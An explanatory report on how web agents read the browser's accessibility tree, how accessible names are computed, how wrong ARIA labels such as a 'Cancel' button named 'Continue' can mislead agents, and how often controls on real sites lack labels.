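# Accessibility-tree perception and mislabeled interface elements in web agents

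## What does a web agent read when it reads the accessibility tree?

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites for a person, for example by opening pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons to book a ticket. Many web agents read the accessibility tree instead of looking at the page. The tree is a text description that browsers prepare for screen readers, the software that reads pages aloud to blind users. Usually the description matches the screen, but sometimes a control's label is missing, vague or false. A vague label is too general to distinguish the control from its neighbours, and a false label contradicts what the page shows. For example, a button that reads "Cancel" on the screen might appear in the tree as "Continue".

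### From HTML to the tree

A browser receives a web page as HTML, text with tags that mark each piece of content as, for example, a heading, link or button. The browser turns the HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), an internal model of the page with an object for every element, attribute and stretch of text. Scripts can change the DOM while the page is open, for instance to update a shopping basket's total without reloading the page. The browser uses the DOM both to draw the page on the screen and to build the accessibility tree, which keeps the elements a user might want to read or operate and drops most of the rest. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in Mozilla's reference for web developers, the browser then passes the tree to the operating system's accessibility interfaces, through which screen readers access it.

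Each object in the tree has four properties. The name, or accessible name, is the short text by which software refers to the element; a link that reads "Read more" has the name "Read more". The role is the kind of element, such as a button, a checkbox or a list. The state is its current condition, such as ticked or unticked. The description is optional further text, such as a sentence on what a table contains. In the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, a button with the words "Post Comment" has the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", which means that a user can reach it from the keyboard.

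Much of this takes the developer no extra effort, because the browser gets the role and name from HTML's own elements: a real button element gets the role "button", and the words inside it become its name. *The Accessibility Tree*, a tutorial for web developers by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, gives the counter-example of a box that looks like a button and reads "Give me tacos" but is built from a generic container. A screen reader cannot identify it as a button. They recommend using the real element instead. Developers can also use ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of HTML attributes that supply a role, name or state, or override the one the browser would have assigned. The attribute aria-label, for instance, sets a name directly. For a picture, which has no words of its own, the developer writes alt text, which the browser normally uses as the name.

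Screen readers also send actions to the browser through the accessibility interface. When a blind user tells the screen reader to press a button, it relays the click, and the browser has to run the same scripts that a mouse click would. A person can therefore operate a page through the tree, and a language model can take that person's place with fairly little extra engineering.

### A checkout page, on the screen and in the tree

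Take an invented checkout page. A shopper sees the heading "Your order" and a photograph of a kettle, with "Blue kettle, £34.00" beside it. Below that come a quantity box containing 1, a ticked box for gift wrap, an empty field for a discount code with a faded "Apply" button next to it, and the total, £37.00. At the bottom sit a small grey button that reads "Cancel" and a wide green one that reads "Place order". An agent would receive something like this:

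```
heading "Your order"  level=1  ref=e2
image "Blue enamel kettle"  ref=e4
text: Blue kettle, £34.00
spinbutton "Quantity"  value=1  ref=e6
checkbox "Gift wrap (+£3.00)"  checked  ref=e7
textbox "Discount code"  ref=e8
button "Apply"  disabled  ref=e9
text: Total £37.00
button "Cancel"  ref=e11
button "Place order"  description="We charge your card now"  ref=e12
```

This is a snapshot, the accessibility tree written out as text, with references the model can use to identify elements. The layout varies from tool to tool. "Spinbutton" is ARIA's word for a number box with up and down arrows. The kettle's name is its alt text. The gift wrap box has the state "checked", the Apply button has the state "disabled", and the last button has a description, which a shopper might see as a tooltip. The snapshot omits colour, size and position, so the text doesn't show that the green button is the one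 the shop wants people to press.

Suppose the user asks the agent to remove the gift wrap and buy the kettle. The program around the model sends it that request, the snapshot and a list of possible actions, such as click, type and scroll. The model matches "gift wrap" to the line ending in e7 and returns a short structured instruction to click e7. The model has no direct control of the browser, so the program looks up e7 in a table that links each reference to a page element and makes the browser click that element. The page's script unticks the box and lowers the total to £34.00. The program then sends the model a fresh snapshot, which shows the box unchecked, and the model returns an instruction to click the button that places the order. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a toolset that developers use to let the model Claude drive a browser, describes the same loop of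 observing and acting, which runs until the model returns ordinary text instead of another action.

Playwright's *Snapshots*, part of the manual for a widely used browser-control tool, explains that a reference is valid only until the page changes. A call with an outdated reference fails with an error that suggests taking a new snapshot. This checks whether the element still exists, but not whether it is what its name suggests. Under Anthropic's scheme, the program returns a brief acknowledgement after a click, such as "Clicked element ref_2", whether or not it was the right button. Claude may also ask for several actions in one turn (click a field, type a word, press Enter), which the program runs in order, stopping only if one fails. Clicking a mislabeled control doesn't count as a failure, so the remaining actions still run.

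An accurate name can still be too vague to identify an element on its own. In Playwright's sample to-do list, each item has a checkbox named "Toggle Todo", so an agent has to use the text on the next line to tell the groceries from the flowers. This is a mild case because the neighbouring text makes clear which item each checkbox belongs to.

### DOM, snapshot or screenshot

A developer could give the model the DOM as HTML instead of the accessibility tree, but the HTML can be much longer. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of a year spent running a commercial browser agent, gives the example of a form's text field labeled "Total Weight (kg)". The field's HTML runs to more than 100 lines, mostly nested containers, styling hooks and decorative icons, with the label, input box and error message in separate places. The accessibility-tree snapshot of the same field has two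 entries, a heading and a textbox, totaling a little over 200 characters. Both entries include the label in their names, and the textbox entry also records that the field is required and that the cursor is in it. To fill in the field, the model issues a command to type into it using its reference number, 39.

This evidence comes from a single, finicky form field, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear because the accessibility tree omits by design what a screen reader doesn't need.

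A snapshot of the accessibility tree doesn't always use fewer tokens than a screenshot. Tokens are the small units in which models take in text and images, and by which their suppliers bill. Playwright's manual rates token use as low for snapshots and high for screenshots, but gives no figures. Anthropic says that a tree read of a typical page "often costs fewer input tokens than a screenshot". A snapshot grows with the page, while a screenshot's token count depends on its dimensions. Anthropic tells developers to cut the text off at 50,000 characters, after which Claude can ask for a smaller part of the tree. That is about 12,500 tokens at four characters to a token, a common rule of thumb for English. *SNAPSHOT OVERFLOW SOLUTION*, Malloy's developer note on a modified version of Playwright's tool, records a single response of 284,335 tokens, more than twenty times as much. One developer's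 bad case doesn't show how many tokens a typical page uses, but it does show that snapshots aren't always small, and it explains why both toolmakers now offer ways to search a snapshot or read only a branch of it.

Besides lowering cost, the accessibility tree helps an agent select the right element. An agent working from a screenshot has to choose a point to click, and Vardanyan found that vision models did this unreliably on dense layouts such as date pickers, where each day is a cell 24 pixels wide. Some developers draw numbered boxes over the screenshot so that the model can answer "click 5", but on a calendar the numbers overlap until the picture is unreadable. A reference from the tree avoids the problem because it identifies one element, however small it is and wherever it has moved. Vardanyan's tests date from 2025, and vision models have improved since, so this advantage has probably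 shrunk.

A screenshot also leaves out information that the tree records, such as whether an element is a button and whether it is enabled. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in their paper on *TACTILE*, a system for controlling desktop applications, that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing either.

The tree can also lack information that is visible on the screen. Design tools and some spreadsheets draw their contents on a canvas, a blank area that a script paints pixel by pixel, and the individual buttons or cells inside it have no entries in the tree. Vardanyan adds that a snapshot may fail to reflect which layer is on top, and then the agent clicks on things behind a pop-up dialog. Developers also leave controls without names. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon that has no accessible name in the snapshot. The model asks for a screenshot, finds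 the gear near the top right corner, and clicks at that point. The settings panel opens, and the agent goes back to reading snapshots.

A tree-reading agent works mainly from a snapshot of the accessibility tree, a screenshot agent works mainly from the rendered image, and a hybrid agent gets both. Whether having both makes a hybrid agent safer or more accurate depends on what it does when they disagree.

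### What current products read

The clearest example of a system that reads the accessibility tree is Microsoft's Playwright MCP, named for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Playwright describes it as operating "on the accessibility tree, not pixels", and by default most of its tools return a new snapshot after every action. This was still the default as of November 2026, and developers have to enable clicking by coordinates. Microsoft's design decision determines the way many agents read web pages, regardless of which company made the model, because the tool works with many assistants, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Codex.

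Anthropic's products differ in how they let Claude view a page or screen. According to documentation from October 2026, its browser use tool lets Claude request either the tree or a screenshot, and click by reference or by coordinate. Anthropic advises reading the tree first and keeping screenshots for questions of layout, images or rendering. Its computer use tool, which operates a whole desktop, relies only on screenshots and coordinates. The documentation is less specific about Claude in Chrome, the browser extension that ordinary subscribers use. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists one permission the extension needs to read text on webpages and another to click, type and take screenshots, but does not mention the accessibility tree. The extension therefore has access to both text and screenshots, but it is unclear which it uses to choose a button.

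OpenAI discloses about as much. Its *Codex Chrome extension* (June 2026) says that screenshots and text Codex reads from a page can become part of the model's context. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026) covers tabs, downloads and signing in. *Using your computer and browser* (August 2026) tells users that ChatGPT can read what is on screen. OpenAI does not explain in any of these whether the text comes from the accessibility tree, the DOM or the image.

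Outsiders have tried to work out what these products read. Vaughan (2026), on an independent blog, links a doubling of speed in Codex's browser feature in June 2026 to a change from screenshots to a structured capture of the DOM. That capture would be a different input from the snapshot discussed in this section, and the before-and-after diagram is Vaughan's reconstruction. Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025 and scheduled for shutdown on August 9, 2026, shows why such reconstructions deserve some caution. Vardanyan tested it and judged its behaviour consistent with an agent driven by screenshots, but OpenAI told site owners in its *Publishers and Developers FAQ* that Atlas used ARIA tags to interpret pages. Both could be true if Atlas was a hybrid, and outside observation did not settle which inputs it used.

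The best evidence on Gemini in Chrome, the assistant inside Google's browser, also comes from a third party. Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, by a search-marketing firm that read Chrome's open source code in 2026, describes a component that builds its own tree of the page. The component starts from the rendering tree, which the browser uses to draw the page, rather than the accessibility tree. It records each element's position, which elements lie on top of others, and why an element appears to be clickable. It also collects aria-label attributes. On the firm's own home page, the component extracted 471 nodes, of which 198 reached Gemini as text with a number for each node. Readers can check the account of the code, but the account of what Gemini receives rests on asking Gemini, which is weaker evidence. The samples in the article contain visible text but no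 aria-labels, so it is unclear whether a false label would reach Gemini by this route.

Google's *Accessibility for agents*, a May 2026 page for web developers, says that agents review the accessibility tree to identify interactive elements, but it doesn't name any specific agent.

According to Vardanyan, the open-source project WebVoyager combines screenshots with text from the page, and Browser Use, a popular open-source framework, builds on that work.

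Anyone worried about false labels can look up what a developers' tool gives the model. That information is mostly unavailable for the products that most people use, and these products change every few months.

### Who writes the name

All of these inputs except the screenshot contain text that the page's author can write separately from what the page displays. Vardanyan's form field has two small examples of this. On the screen, an asterisk follows "Total Weight (kg)" to mark the field as required. The page's author gave the asterisk an aria-label, so the field's name in the snapshot is "Total Weight (kg) Required question". The HTML also contains a prompt inside the input box, "Your answer", but marks it as hidden from assistive software, so it doesn't appear in the snapshot.

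Both differences are meant to help. A blind user is better off hearing "Required question" than "star". ARIA exists to allow such substitutions, and it works only because the browser accepts the author's text without checking that it matches the screen. A browser that required a match would reject good substitutions as well as bad ones, and it would have to interpret the words to tell them apart.

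According to Boxhall and colleagues, the browser translates the page into a tree and passes actions back, while developers must make sure that important elements have correct roles and states, and must specify their names. If a developer gets a name wrong, the browser passes it on unchanged. The agent therefore reads the name the developer wrote, and no step between the HTML and the agent compares that name with the visible page.

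A page can hold two texts for one button, one for the screen and one for the accessibility tree. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) overlooks this when it recommends the tree over a separate text copy of a page because the browser builds the tree from the same page people see, leaving "nothing to cloak". The article later warns that a wrong ARIA attribute fills the tree with confident and possibly incorrect information, which is worse for an agent than a gap. This warning is sounder than the earlier claim, because a false name gives the agent no reason to take a screenshot, as the gear icon's missing name did.

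A single wrong attribute could make the snapshot of the checkout page misleading. Suppose the developer made the grey button by copying one from an earlier step of the order, changed the visible word to "Cancel", and overlooked an aria-label that still reads "Continue". A shopper still sees "Cancel", but the second line from the bottom of the snapshot is now `button "Continue", ref=e11`. An agent trying to complete the purchase may well choose it, and the program will look up e11, click the Cancel button, and report that the click succeeded.

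## How can a button that shows "Cancel" be announced as "Continue"?

The leftover aria-label on the checkout page takes effect because a browser checks several places for a control's name in a fixed order, and the words on the control come near the end. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's standards, sets this order. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) is a working draft, and version 1.1 remains the official recommendation, but both rank the sources discussed here in the same order.

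### How a browser computes a name

The computation takes one element and produces a plain-text string. A few roles are not allowed to have a name, and for those the browser returns an empty string. For any other element, it works through the following steps and normally stops at the first source that yields some text.

1. The browser checks whether the page hides the element. A hidden element gets an empty name, unless the browser is reading it in order to name something else.
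2. It looks for aria-labelledby, an attribute that lists the identifiers of other elements on the page. The browser joins the text of those elements, with a space between them.
3. It looks for aria-label, which contains the name itself.
4. It looks for one of HTML's own labels, such as the label element that goes with a form field or the alt text of an image.
5. It reads the element's own text, including the text of anything inside it and any words that a stylesheet adds before or after. Buttons and links allow this step. Text boxes don't, because the text inside a text box is whatever somebody has typed there.
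6. It falls back on the title attribute, which desktop browsers usually show as a tooltip.

The draft has another step for labels that contain a control. If a checkbox's label reads "Remind me in 5 minutes" and the 5 is in a number box, the browser includes the box's current value in the checkbox's name.

An aria-label takes precedence over a button's visible text because W3C wants names to appear "in a manner consistent with author intent". A developer who adds an aria-label to a button that already has text presumably did so for a reason.

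An aria-label replaces an element's visible text instead of adding to it. a11ybot's *2.5.3 Label in Name*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a button that reads "Submit" and has the aria-label "Send form". The button's name is then just "Send form". A developer who only wants to add detail has to repeat the visible words in the aria-label, as in "Add to cart -- hiking boots, $79" for a button that reads "Add to cart". The same replacement happens on form fields. In another of a11ybot's examples, the visible label reads "Email address" and the aria-label reads "Enter your corporate login ID". An agent that reads the accessibility tree would probably type the login ID into the email box.

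At step 5, the browser runs the whole computation again on each piece of content inside the button, so an aria-label on an inner element can supply the name even though the button's own tag has no aria-label.

### A Cancel button with the name "Continue"

Here is the checkout page's grey button in HTML, with a script that cancels the order when somebody clicks it:

```
<button aria-label="Continue" onclick="cancelOrder()">Cancel</button>
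```

The browser computes its name as follows.

| Step | What the browser finds | Name so far |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A button, which may have a name | none |
| Hidden content | The button is visible, so the browser goes on | none |
| aria-labelledby | No such attribute | none |
| aria-label | "Continue" | "Continue" |
| HTML's own label | The browser has already stopped | "Continue" |
| The button's own text | The browser never gets to "Cancel" | "Continue" |
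| title | The browser never gets here either | "Continue" |

Without the aria-label, the browser would take the name "Cancel" from the button's own text. Adding the title "Stop this order" would not change the name, because the browser would use the title as the button's description. An aria-labelledby pointing to the page's heading would outrank the aria-label and give the button the name "Your order".

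In Playwright's format, the button's line in the snapshot is:

```
- button "Continue" [ref=e11]
```

Whether the word "Cancel" appears in the snapshot depends on the program that writes it. By default, Puppeteer, a browser-control library from Google (2018), drops most of what is inside a button, keeping only inner elements that can receive keyboard focus or are controls themselves. The word "Cancel" is neither, so the snapshot shows only the button's name, "Continue". Chrome DevTools for agents, a server through which coding assistants control Chrome, uses Puppeteer, so this filter probably affects what those assistants read. Puppeteer doesn't filter links this way, so the same mistake on a link would produce a link named "Continue" with the text "Cancel" nested under it.

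Other snapshot writers keep a button's inner text as well as its name. The Rust library browser-use, which shares its name with the better-known framework, has a routine ported from Playwright. When an element contains only a single piece of text, the routine prints that text after the name, so the button would appear as `button "Continue": Cancel` (with its element reference left out here). Playwright's snapshots may well do the same, though the port may have drifted from the original. A model that receives both words can detect the conflict, but it still has to determine which one describes the button.

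The click doesn't depend on the button's name. Playwright's tool finds the button by its reference, and Puppeteer keeps a handle to the real element with each entry in its snapshot. The browser clicks the button, which runs cancelOrder() and cancels the order. The agent asked for "Continue" and the program reports a successful click, so the agent's first chance to notice the error is in the next snapshot, which might show an empty basket.

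### A Save button and a Cancel button with swapped names

Now suppose the shopper has edited a delivery address, and the form ends with two buttons whose aria-labels are the wrong way round:

```
<button aria-label="Cancel" onclick="saveAddress()">Save</button>
<button aria-label="Save" onclick="discardChanges()">Cancel</button>
```

If the writer keeps only the names, the snapshot contains:

```
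- button "Cancel" [ref=e21]
- button "Save" [ref=e22]
```

An agent clicks e22 to save the address and e21 to discard the changes, but each button does the opposite.

This pair is harder to catch than the single button on the checkout page. An agent trying to abandon the order there would look for "Cancel", fail to find it, and have some reason to take a screenshot. Here each expected name appears once. The order of the buttons doesn't help, because sites differ on which comes first. The next snapshot may not help either, since both buttons probably close the form and return the shopper to the same page. The agent would have to reread the saved address to find out that it was still the old one.

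### Other ways the tree can contradict the page

An aria-labelledby attribute can point to the wrong text, or to text that used to be right. Suppose a site keeps every checkout step in one page and hides the ones not in use. The Cancel button's aria-labelledby points to the word "Continue" in an earlier step, which is now hidden. Hidden text normally contributes nothing to a name, but W3C makes an exception for text that aria-labelledby refers to directly, so the button is named "Continue". If the hidden word were deleted, the identifier would match nothing and the browser would use "Cancel" instead. These mistakes are hard to spot in the HTML because the attribute contains identifiers, such as "i23 i26" in Vardanyan's form field, rather than words.

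Alt text can misname a link that consists only of a picture. Suppose the picture shows a button with the word "Cancel" on it, and its alt text is "Continue". The link has no text of its own, so the browser uses the picture's alt text, and the link is named "Continue" in the tree. According to Playwright's *Snapshot testing*, a guide to using snapshots in automated tests, the snapshot prints a link's destination under its name. An address such as /basket/empty would be a clue that "Continue" is the wrong name, but a button has no address to print.

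Roles can also mislead. If a developer adds role="button" to a link that reads "Account", the tree shows a button named "Account". An agent might expect it to open a menu on the same page, but clicking it loads a new page, and the references in the old snapshot stop working. This is mostly a nuisance. A developer can also remove an element's role by marking it as decoration, but under the ARIA standard the browser should ignore this if the element can receive keyboard focus. W3C's *Proposed Visible label is part of accessible name*, a draft rule for testing websites, notes that browsers and assistive software differ in how they implement this.

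False states are more worrying, because an agent may act on them without reading the name again. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on the trouble blind people have navigating websites, and lists misuse of ARIA among the failures documented in user studies. Such misuse can leave a checkbox ticked on the screen but unticked in the tree. Under the ARIA standard, the browser should report a native HTML checkbox's own state and ignore an aria-checked attribute that disagrees. A checkbox built from generic elements has no such protection, because the ARIA attribute is the only state the browser has. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025), a paper on repairing faulty pages with language models, includes a sample page that combines the two kinds. Each native checkbox sits inside a label to which the developer has also given the role "checkbox" and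 the fixed state "unticked". When somebody ticks the native box, the label still counts as an unticked checkbox unless a script updates it.

The rule for native controls also has a gap. Vitest's *ARIA Snapshots*, the manual for another testing tool with nearly the same format as Playwright's, shows that a button with the attribute aria-disabled="true" appears in the snapshot as disabled. The attribute changes only the tree, and the button still responds to clicks unless the developer also blocks them, so an agent may give up on a button that works. The format also prints a state only when it is active, so a ticked checkbox has "[checked]" after its name and an unticked one has nothing. If a developer builds a checkbox and forgets to supply its state, its line in the snapshot is the same as that of an unticked box, which makes the error harder to notice than a missing name.

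The attribute aria-hidden="true" removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen. Developers use it for decorative icons. If it is set on a working Cancel button, a shopper can see and click the button, but the button is missing from the agent's snapshot, and the agent could reasonably conclude that the order can't be cancelled. According to W3C's test rule, some browsers keep such an element in the tree if it can receive keyboard focus, so two agents on different browsers could get different lists of controls from the same page.

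Finally, the tree can contain text that isn't on the screen. W3C counts text as hidden if the page's styling switches it off, but not if the styling moves it off the edge of the screen, puts it behind another object or makes it fully transparent. Many developers rely on this to give screen-reader users extra context. A button that shows "Cancel" might contain the off-screen words "and return to basket", which makes its name "Cancel and return to basket". If the off-screen words were "and continue to payment", the name would be false, and no ARIA attribute would be involved. A standalone off-screen sentence, such as "Gift wrap is free today", would appear in the snapshot with nothing to distinguish it from the sentences a shopper can see.

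### Missing, vague and false labels

A label is missing if the browser reaches the end of the computation without finding any text. With a vague or a false label the browser does find a name, and a false one may contradict what the control does as well as what the page shows. (A false role or state counts as a false label too.) For the grey button on the checkout page, the three faults would produce these three lines:

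```
- button [ref=e11]
- button "Click here" [ref=e11]
- button "Continue" [ref=e11]
```

Elements without a name are somewhat rarer than developers' neglect would suggest, because the browser can take a name from many sources. Vitest's manual shows a search box with no label, which the browser names "Search" after its placeholder, the faint prompt inside the box. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), a study of the recorded Android screens behind computer-use agents, similarly notes that an element without a description may still have hint text or an associated label that a screen reader can announce.

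An agent can detect a missing label because the tree still lists the button, but without a name. It can then take a screenshot to find out what the button does, as in Playwright's example of the gear icon. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* recommends this kind of repair, in which software complements the tree by recovering an element's meaning from the pixels. The software can use missing labels to find the elements that need repair.

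A vague label gives a weaker warning. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes links in a Google search panel whose names are valid under W3C's rules but make no sense on their own. Sighted people understand them from their surroundings, which the name computation doesn't use. Screen-reader users run into this problem when they list all the links on a page and hear the names without the text between them. A full snapshot includes the neighbouring text, as it did for the groceries and the flowers in the to-do list, but an agent loses that context if it searches a long snapshot for matching names or reads only one branch to save tokens.

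A button falsely labeled "Continue" produces exactly the same line as a correctly labeled one, so a model can't detect the fault by reading the line more carefully. Any evidence has to come from the picture, a link's address, inner text that the snapshot writer happened to keep, or what the page does after the click. Blind users have much the same problem. In a11ybot's example, the fault becomes apparent when a sighted colleague says "click the Search button" but the screen reader has only announced "Find items".

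Fathallah and colleagues group the faults differently. They call a fault "syntactic" when the markup is missing or malformed, and "semantic" when it is present but not meaningful. The semantic group includes both vague text, such as the alt text "image" on a photograph, and false text, such as a button label that doesn't reflect the button's action. This grouping makes sense for repairing pages, because in both cases somebody has to understand the content and write better text. It also matches the limits of rule-based testing tools, which can confirm that alt text exists but not that it fits the picture. But vague and false labels affect an agent choosing a button differently. It may hesitate or guess when the label is "Click here", whereas a false "Continue" looks like a good answer.

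### What the accessibility standard requires

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C standard that testers check websites against, prohibit the name on the checkout page's grey button. Success criterion 2.5.3, "Label in Name", requires that if a control has a visible text label, its accessible name "contains the text that is presented visually". It belongs to Level A, the minimum level of conformance. The grey button fails because its visible label is "Cancel" but its accessible name is "Continue". Both buttons in the swapped pair also fail.

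W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* explains that the criterion is mainly for people who control a computer by voice, many of whom can see the screen. It was not meant for agents. Voice users read "Cancel" on a button and say "click Cancel", and the software searches the accessible names for a match. If a button shows "Submit" but its name is "Send form", the command "click Submit" finds no match. W3C also warns that a name that differs from the visible label can work as a hidden command. On a page with our grey button, a shopper who said "click Continue", meaning another button, could cancel the order.

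This mismatch affects speech users and tree-reading agents differently. A speech user says the word on the screen and the software looks for it in the tree, so the command usually fails at once and exposes the mismatch. An agent both reads "Continue" from the tree and acts through the tree, so its click succeeds and the mismatch goes unnoticed. The criterion covers only part of this problem, which is worse for agents than for the people it was designed to protect.

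W3C's proposed test rule turns the criterion into a procedure for buttons, links and similar controls that have an aria-label or aria-labelledby. The tester takes the visible text and the accessible name, deletes anything in round brackets, ignores capitalization, punctuation and symbols, and splits what is left into words. The control passes if the words of the visible text appear in the name in the same order with nothing in between, even if the name has extra words before or after them.

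The table applies this procedure to six controls. The "X" button, the specification button and the sum are W3C examples. The film titles also come from W3C, but the mismatch between them is invented. The two "Cancel" buttons are invented too.

| Visible text | Accessible name | Result | Could the name mislead an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Cancel gift wrap | passes | yes, if the button cancels the whole order |
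| Cancel | Do not cancel | passes | yes |
| X | anything | passes | yes, depending on the name |
| Dune (1984 film) | Dune (2021 film) | passes | yes |
| Download specification | Download the specification | fails | no |
| 11×3=33 | 11 times 3 equals 33 | fails | no |

The accessible name "Cancel gift wrap" is probably the most realistic of the dangerous cases. It begins with the visible word, which W3C recommends as best practice, and a speech user who says "click Cancel" gets the expected result. But an agent that reads the accessibility tree and only wants to remove the gift wrap would cancel the order.

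The "X" button passes because W3C treats the letter as a symbol for closing something, not as a word. A different criterion, on text alternatives, is supposed to ensure its name is suitable. A control with no visible text, such as the gear icon, falls outside 2.5.3 for a similar reason. The film titles pass because people using speech input seldom say the part in brackets. W3C acknowledges that brackets sometimes contain essential information and asks developers who leave it out of the name to supply it another way, but the proposed test does not check that they have.

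The criterion also applies only to names, so it does not cover false roles or states. It does not require the visible text to be true either. A button that reads "Continue", has the name "Continue" and cancels the order would pass, although it would mislead a shopper and an agent equally.

A count of 2.5.3 failures is a poor estimate of the number of false labels. It includes harmless rewordings. An agent would have no trouble with "Download the specification", and the name "11 times 3 equals 33" may well have been an attempt to help people who listen to the page. It also includes controls that have a visible label but no accessible name, and it leaves out every false label that contains the visible text. Testing tools add some uncertainty because Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* lists the check for this mismatch in axe-core, a widely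 used testing engine, as experimental.

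## How often are controls on real sites unlabeled or wrongly labeled?

About one in ten buttons and one in four form fields on the web have no accessible name. There is no good estimate of how many names are wrong across a large sample of real sites. Software can check millions of pages for missing names, but someone has to judge whether an existing name is accurate. The closest substitute is a count of pages where a control's name differs from its visible text, and many of those differences are harmless.

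### A million home pages

The best-known survey is the WebAIM Million, in which an accessibility organisation at Utah State University tests the home pages of the million top-ranked websites each year. A tool called WAVE examines each page's DOM after scripts and styles have run, and looks for faults that are very likely to break WCAG (WebAIM, 2025). The survey leaves out pages that return an error or have fewer than ten elements.

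In February 2026, WAVE found at least one such fault on 95.9% of the home pages, according to Search Engine Journal. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier.

Neither figure is a good measure of the problems a tree-reading agent faces, because the most common error is text too faint against its background, which doesn't affect the accessibility tree. Such low-contrast text appeared on 83.9% of pages in 2026, and the year before it accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page. Most of the other common errors do affect the tree. In 2026, 53.1% of home pages had an image without alt text, 51% had a form field without a label, 46.3% had an empty link and 30.6% had an empty button, meaning a link or button with no text that could serve as its name.

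Compared with 2025, the share of pages with missing alt text fell by 2.4 percentage points, while the other three shares rose by between 0.9 and 2.8 points. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the overall failure rate for every year since 2019, when it was 97.8%, and suggests that a statistician would treat the latest rise, from 94.8%, as normal variation. A survey of a million pages has too little sampling error to explain the rise, but the list of top sites also changes from year to year, so one rise after six years of small improvements is weak evidence of a trend. Missing labels have been common in every year of the survey.

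All of these figures are shares of pages with at least one fault, so a page with forty buttons counts towards the 30.6% even if only one is empty. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of an annual report that draws on a monthly crawl of 17 million sites, counts individual controls instead. It found that 9% of buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages had no accessible name. About 25% of form inputs had none on either type of page.

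WebAIM's categories also don't correspond exactly to missing labels in the tree. An image without alt text may be decoration, which an agent can safely ignore. The missing text matters more when the image is a link. In the 2025 data, 44% of the images without alt text were links, or nearly five per home page, and one in five linked images had no alt text.

Some of the form fields that WebAIM counts as unlabeled would have a name in an accessibility-tree snapshot. WebAIM counts a field as labeled only if it has a label element, an aria-label, an aria-labelledby or a title. Browsers also use the placeholder, and HTTP Archive found that about a quarter of inputs get their names that way. The placeholder might be a good name, such as "Search", or it might only show the expected format, such as "DD/MM/YYYY", in which case an agent can't tell from the name whether the field is for a date of birth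 or a date of travel.

### Missing labels cluster

An agent's chance of meeting an unlabeled field depends heavily on which site it is using. The 2025 figures show this with a little arithmetic. The average home page had 6.3 form inputs, and 34.2% of all inputs had no proper label. Suppose that every input had the same 34.2% chance of lacking a label, regardless of the inputs around it. A form with six inputs would then have all six labels with probability 0.658⁶, or about 8%, and would lack at least one with probability

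1 − 0.658⁶ ≈ 0.92

WebAIM found an unlabeled field on 48.2% of pages. If the missing labels had been spread randomly across fields, about 92% of pages would have had one, so the missing labels were concentrated on about half of the pages.

The calculation exaggerates how far careless sites are to blame, because home pages don't all have six inputs. A page with no inputs can't lack a label, and a page with only a search box would have a 34% chance of lacking one, rather than 92%. Uneven numbers of inputs would therefore lower the expected share even if labels went missing at random. But the numbers would have to be very uneven to account for the whole difference, for example with about half of all home pages having no inputs and the other half averaging thirteen.

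A second calculation does not assume independence. If 34.2% of 6.3 inputs lacked a label, the average page had about 2.2 unlabeled fields. All of them were on 48.2% of the pages, so affected pages averaged about 4.5. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports an average of 6.9 inputs per page, a third of them without a proper label, and 51% of pages affected, which also gives about 4.5 per affected page. An agent that finds one unlabeled field should therefore expect more on the same page.

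Accessibility faults overall are just as uneven. WCAG Repair's *Web Accessibility Statistics 2026* (2026), a report by a company that offers accessibility scans, covers 2.65 million websites. The median site had 12 faults, but the mean was 49.8 because 13.1% of sites had a hundred or more. These counts include low contrast and other faults that don't affect names, so they are only indirect evidence that labeling faults are uneven too. An average across the whole web describes few actual sites, since an agent would find nearly every control named on many sites and page after page of unnamed controls on some.

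### Other sites and other tests

The rates vary a good deal with the sample and the testing tool. *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) reports an independent developer's audit of 59,400 product pages, run in the week from July 29, 2026. The pages came from online shops that ranked among the world's top million sites and used Shopify or WooCommerce, two widely used systems for building online stores. The audit used Google's Lighthouse, which runs the testing engine axe-core. WCAG Repair also used axe-core, on a sample that leans towards small businesses. The table gives the share of pages (or, in the last column, of sites) with at least one fault of each kind.

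| Fault | WebAIM Million 2026, home pages | Davies, shop product pages | WCAG Repair, mostly small-business sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link without a useful name | 46.3% | 53% | 30.1% |
| Image without alt text | 53.1% | 27% | 13.7% |
| Button without a name | 30.6% | not in the six commonest faults | 6.5% |
| Form field without a label | 51% | not in the six commonest faults | 4.6% |

In the last row, one figure is eleven times the other. WCAG Repair's percentages are lower bounds because the company stored at most ten types of fault per site, but only 3.3% of its scans reached that limit. The rest of the difference probably comes from simpler sites with fewer forms and from different rules about what counts as a label. The finding that half of pages have unlabeled forms describes popular home pages tested under WAVE's rules.

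The results are most consistent for links. The share of pages or sites with at least one link that a screen reader or agent could not identify by name ranged from 30% to 53% across the samples.

Severe faults are no rarer on popular sites. Davies found a fault of the most severe type on 69% of product pages from shops in the top 100,000 sites, against 63% for shops ranked between 500,000 and a million. The type of site matters more than its popularity. In WebAIM's 2025 data, shopping home pages averaged 71.2 errors and government home pages averaged 37.2.

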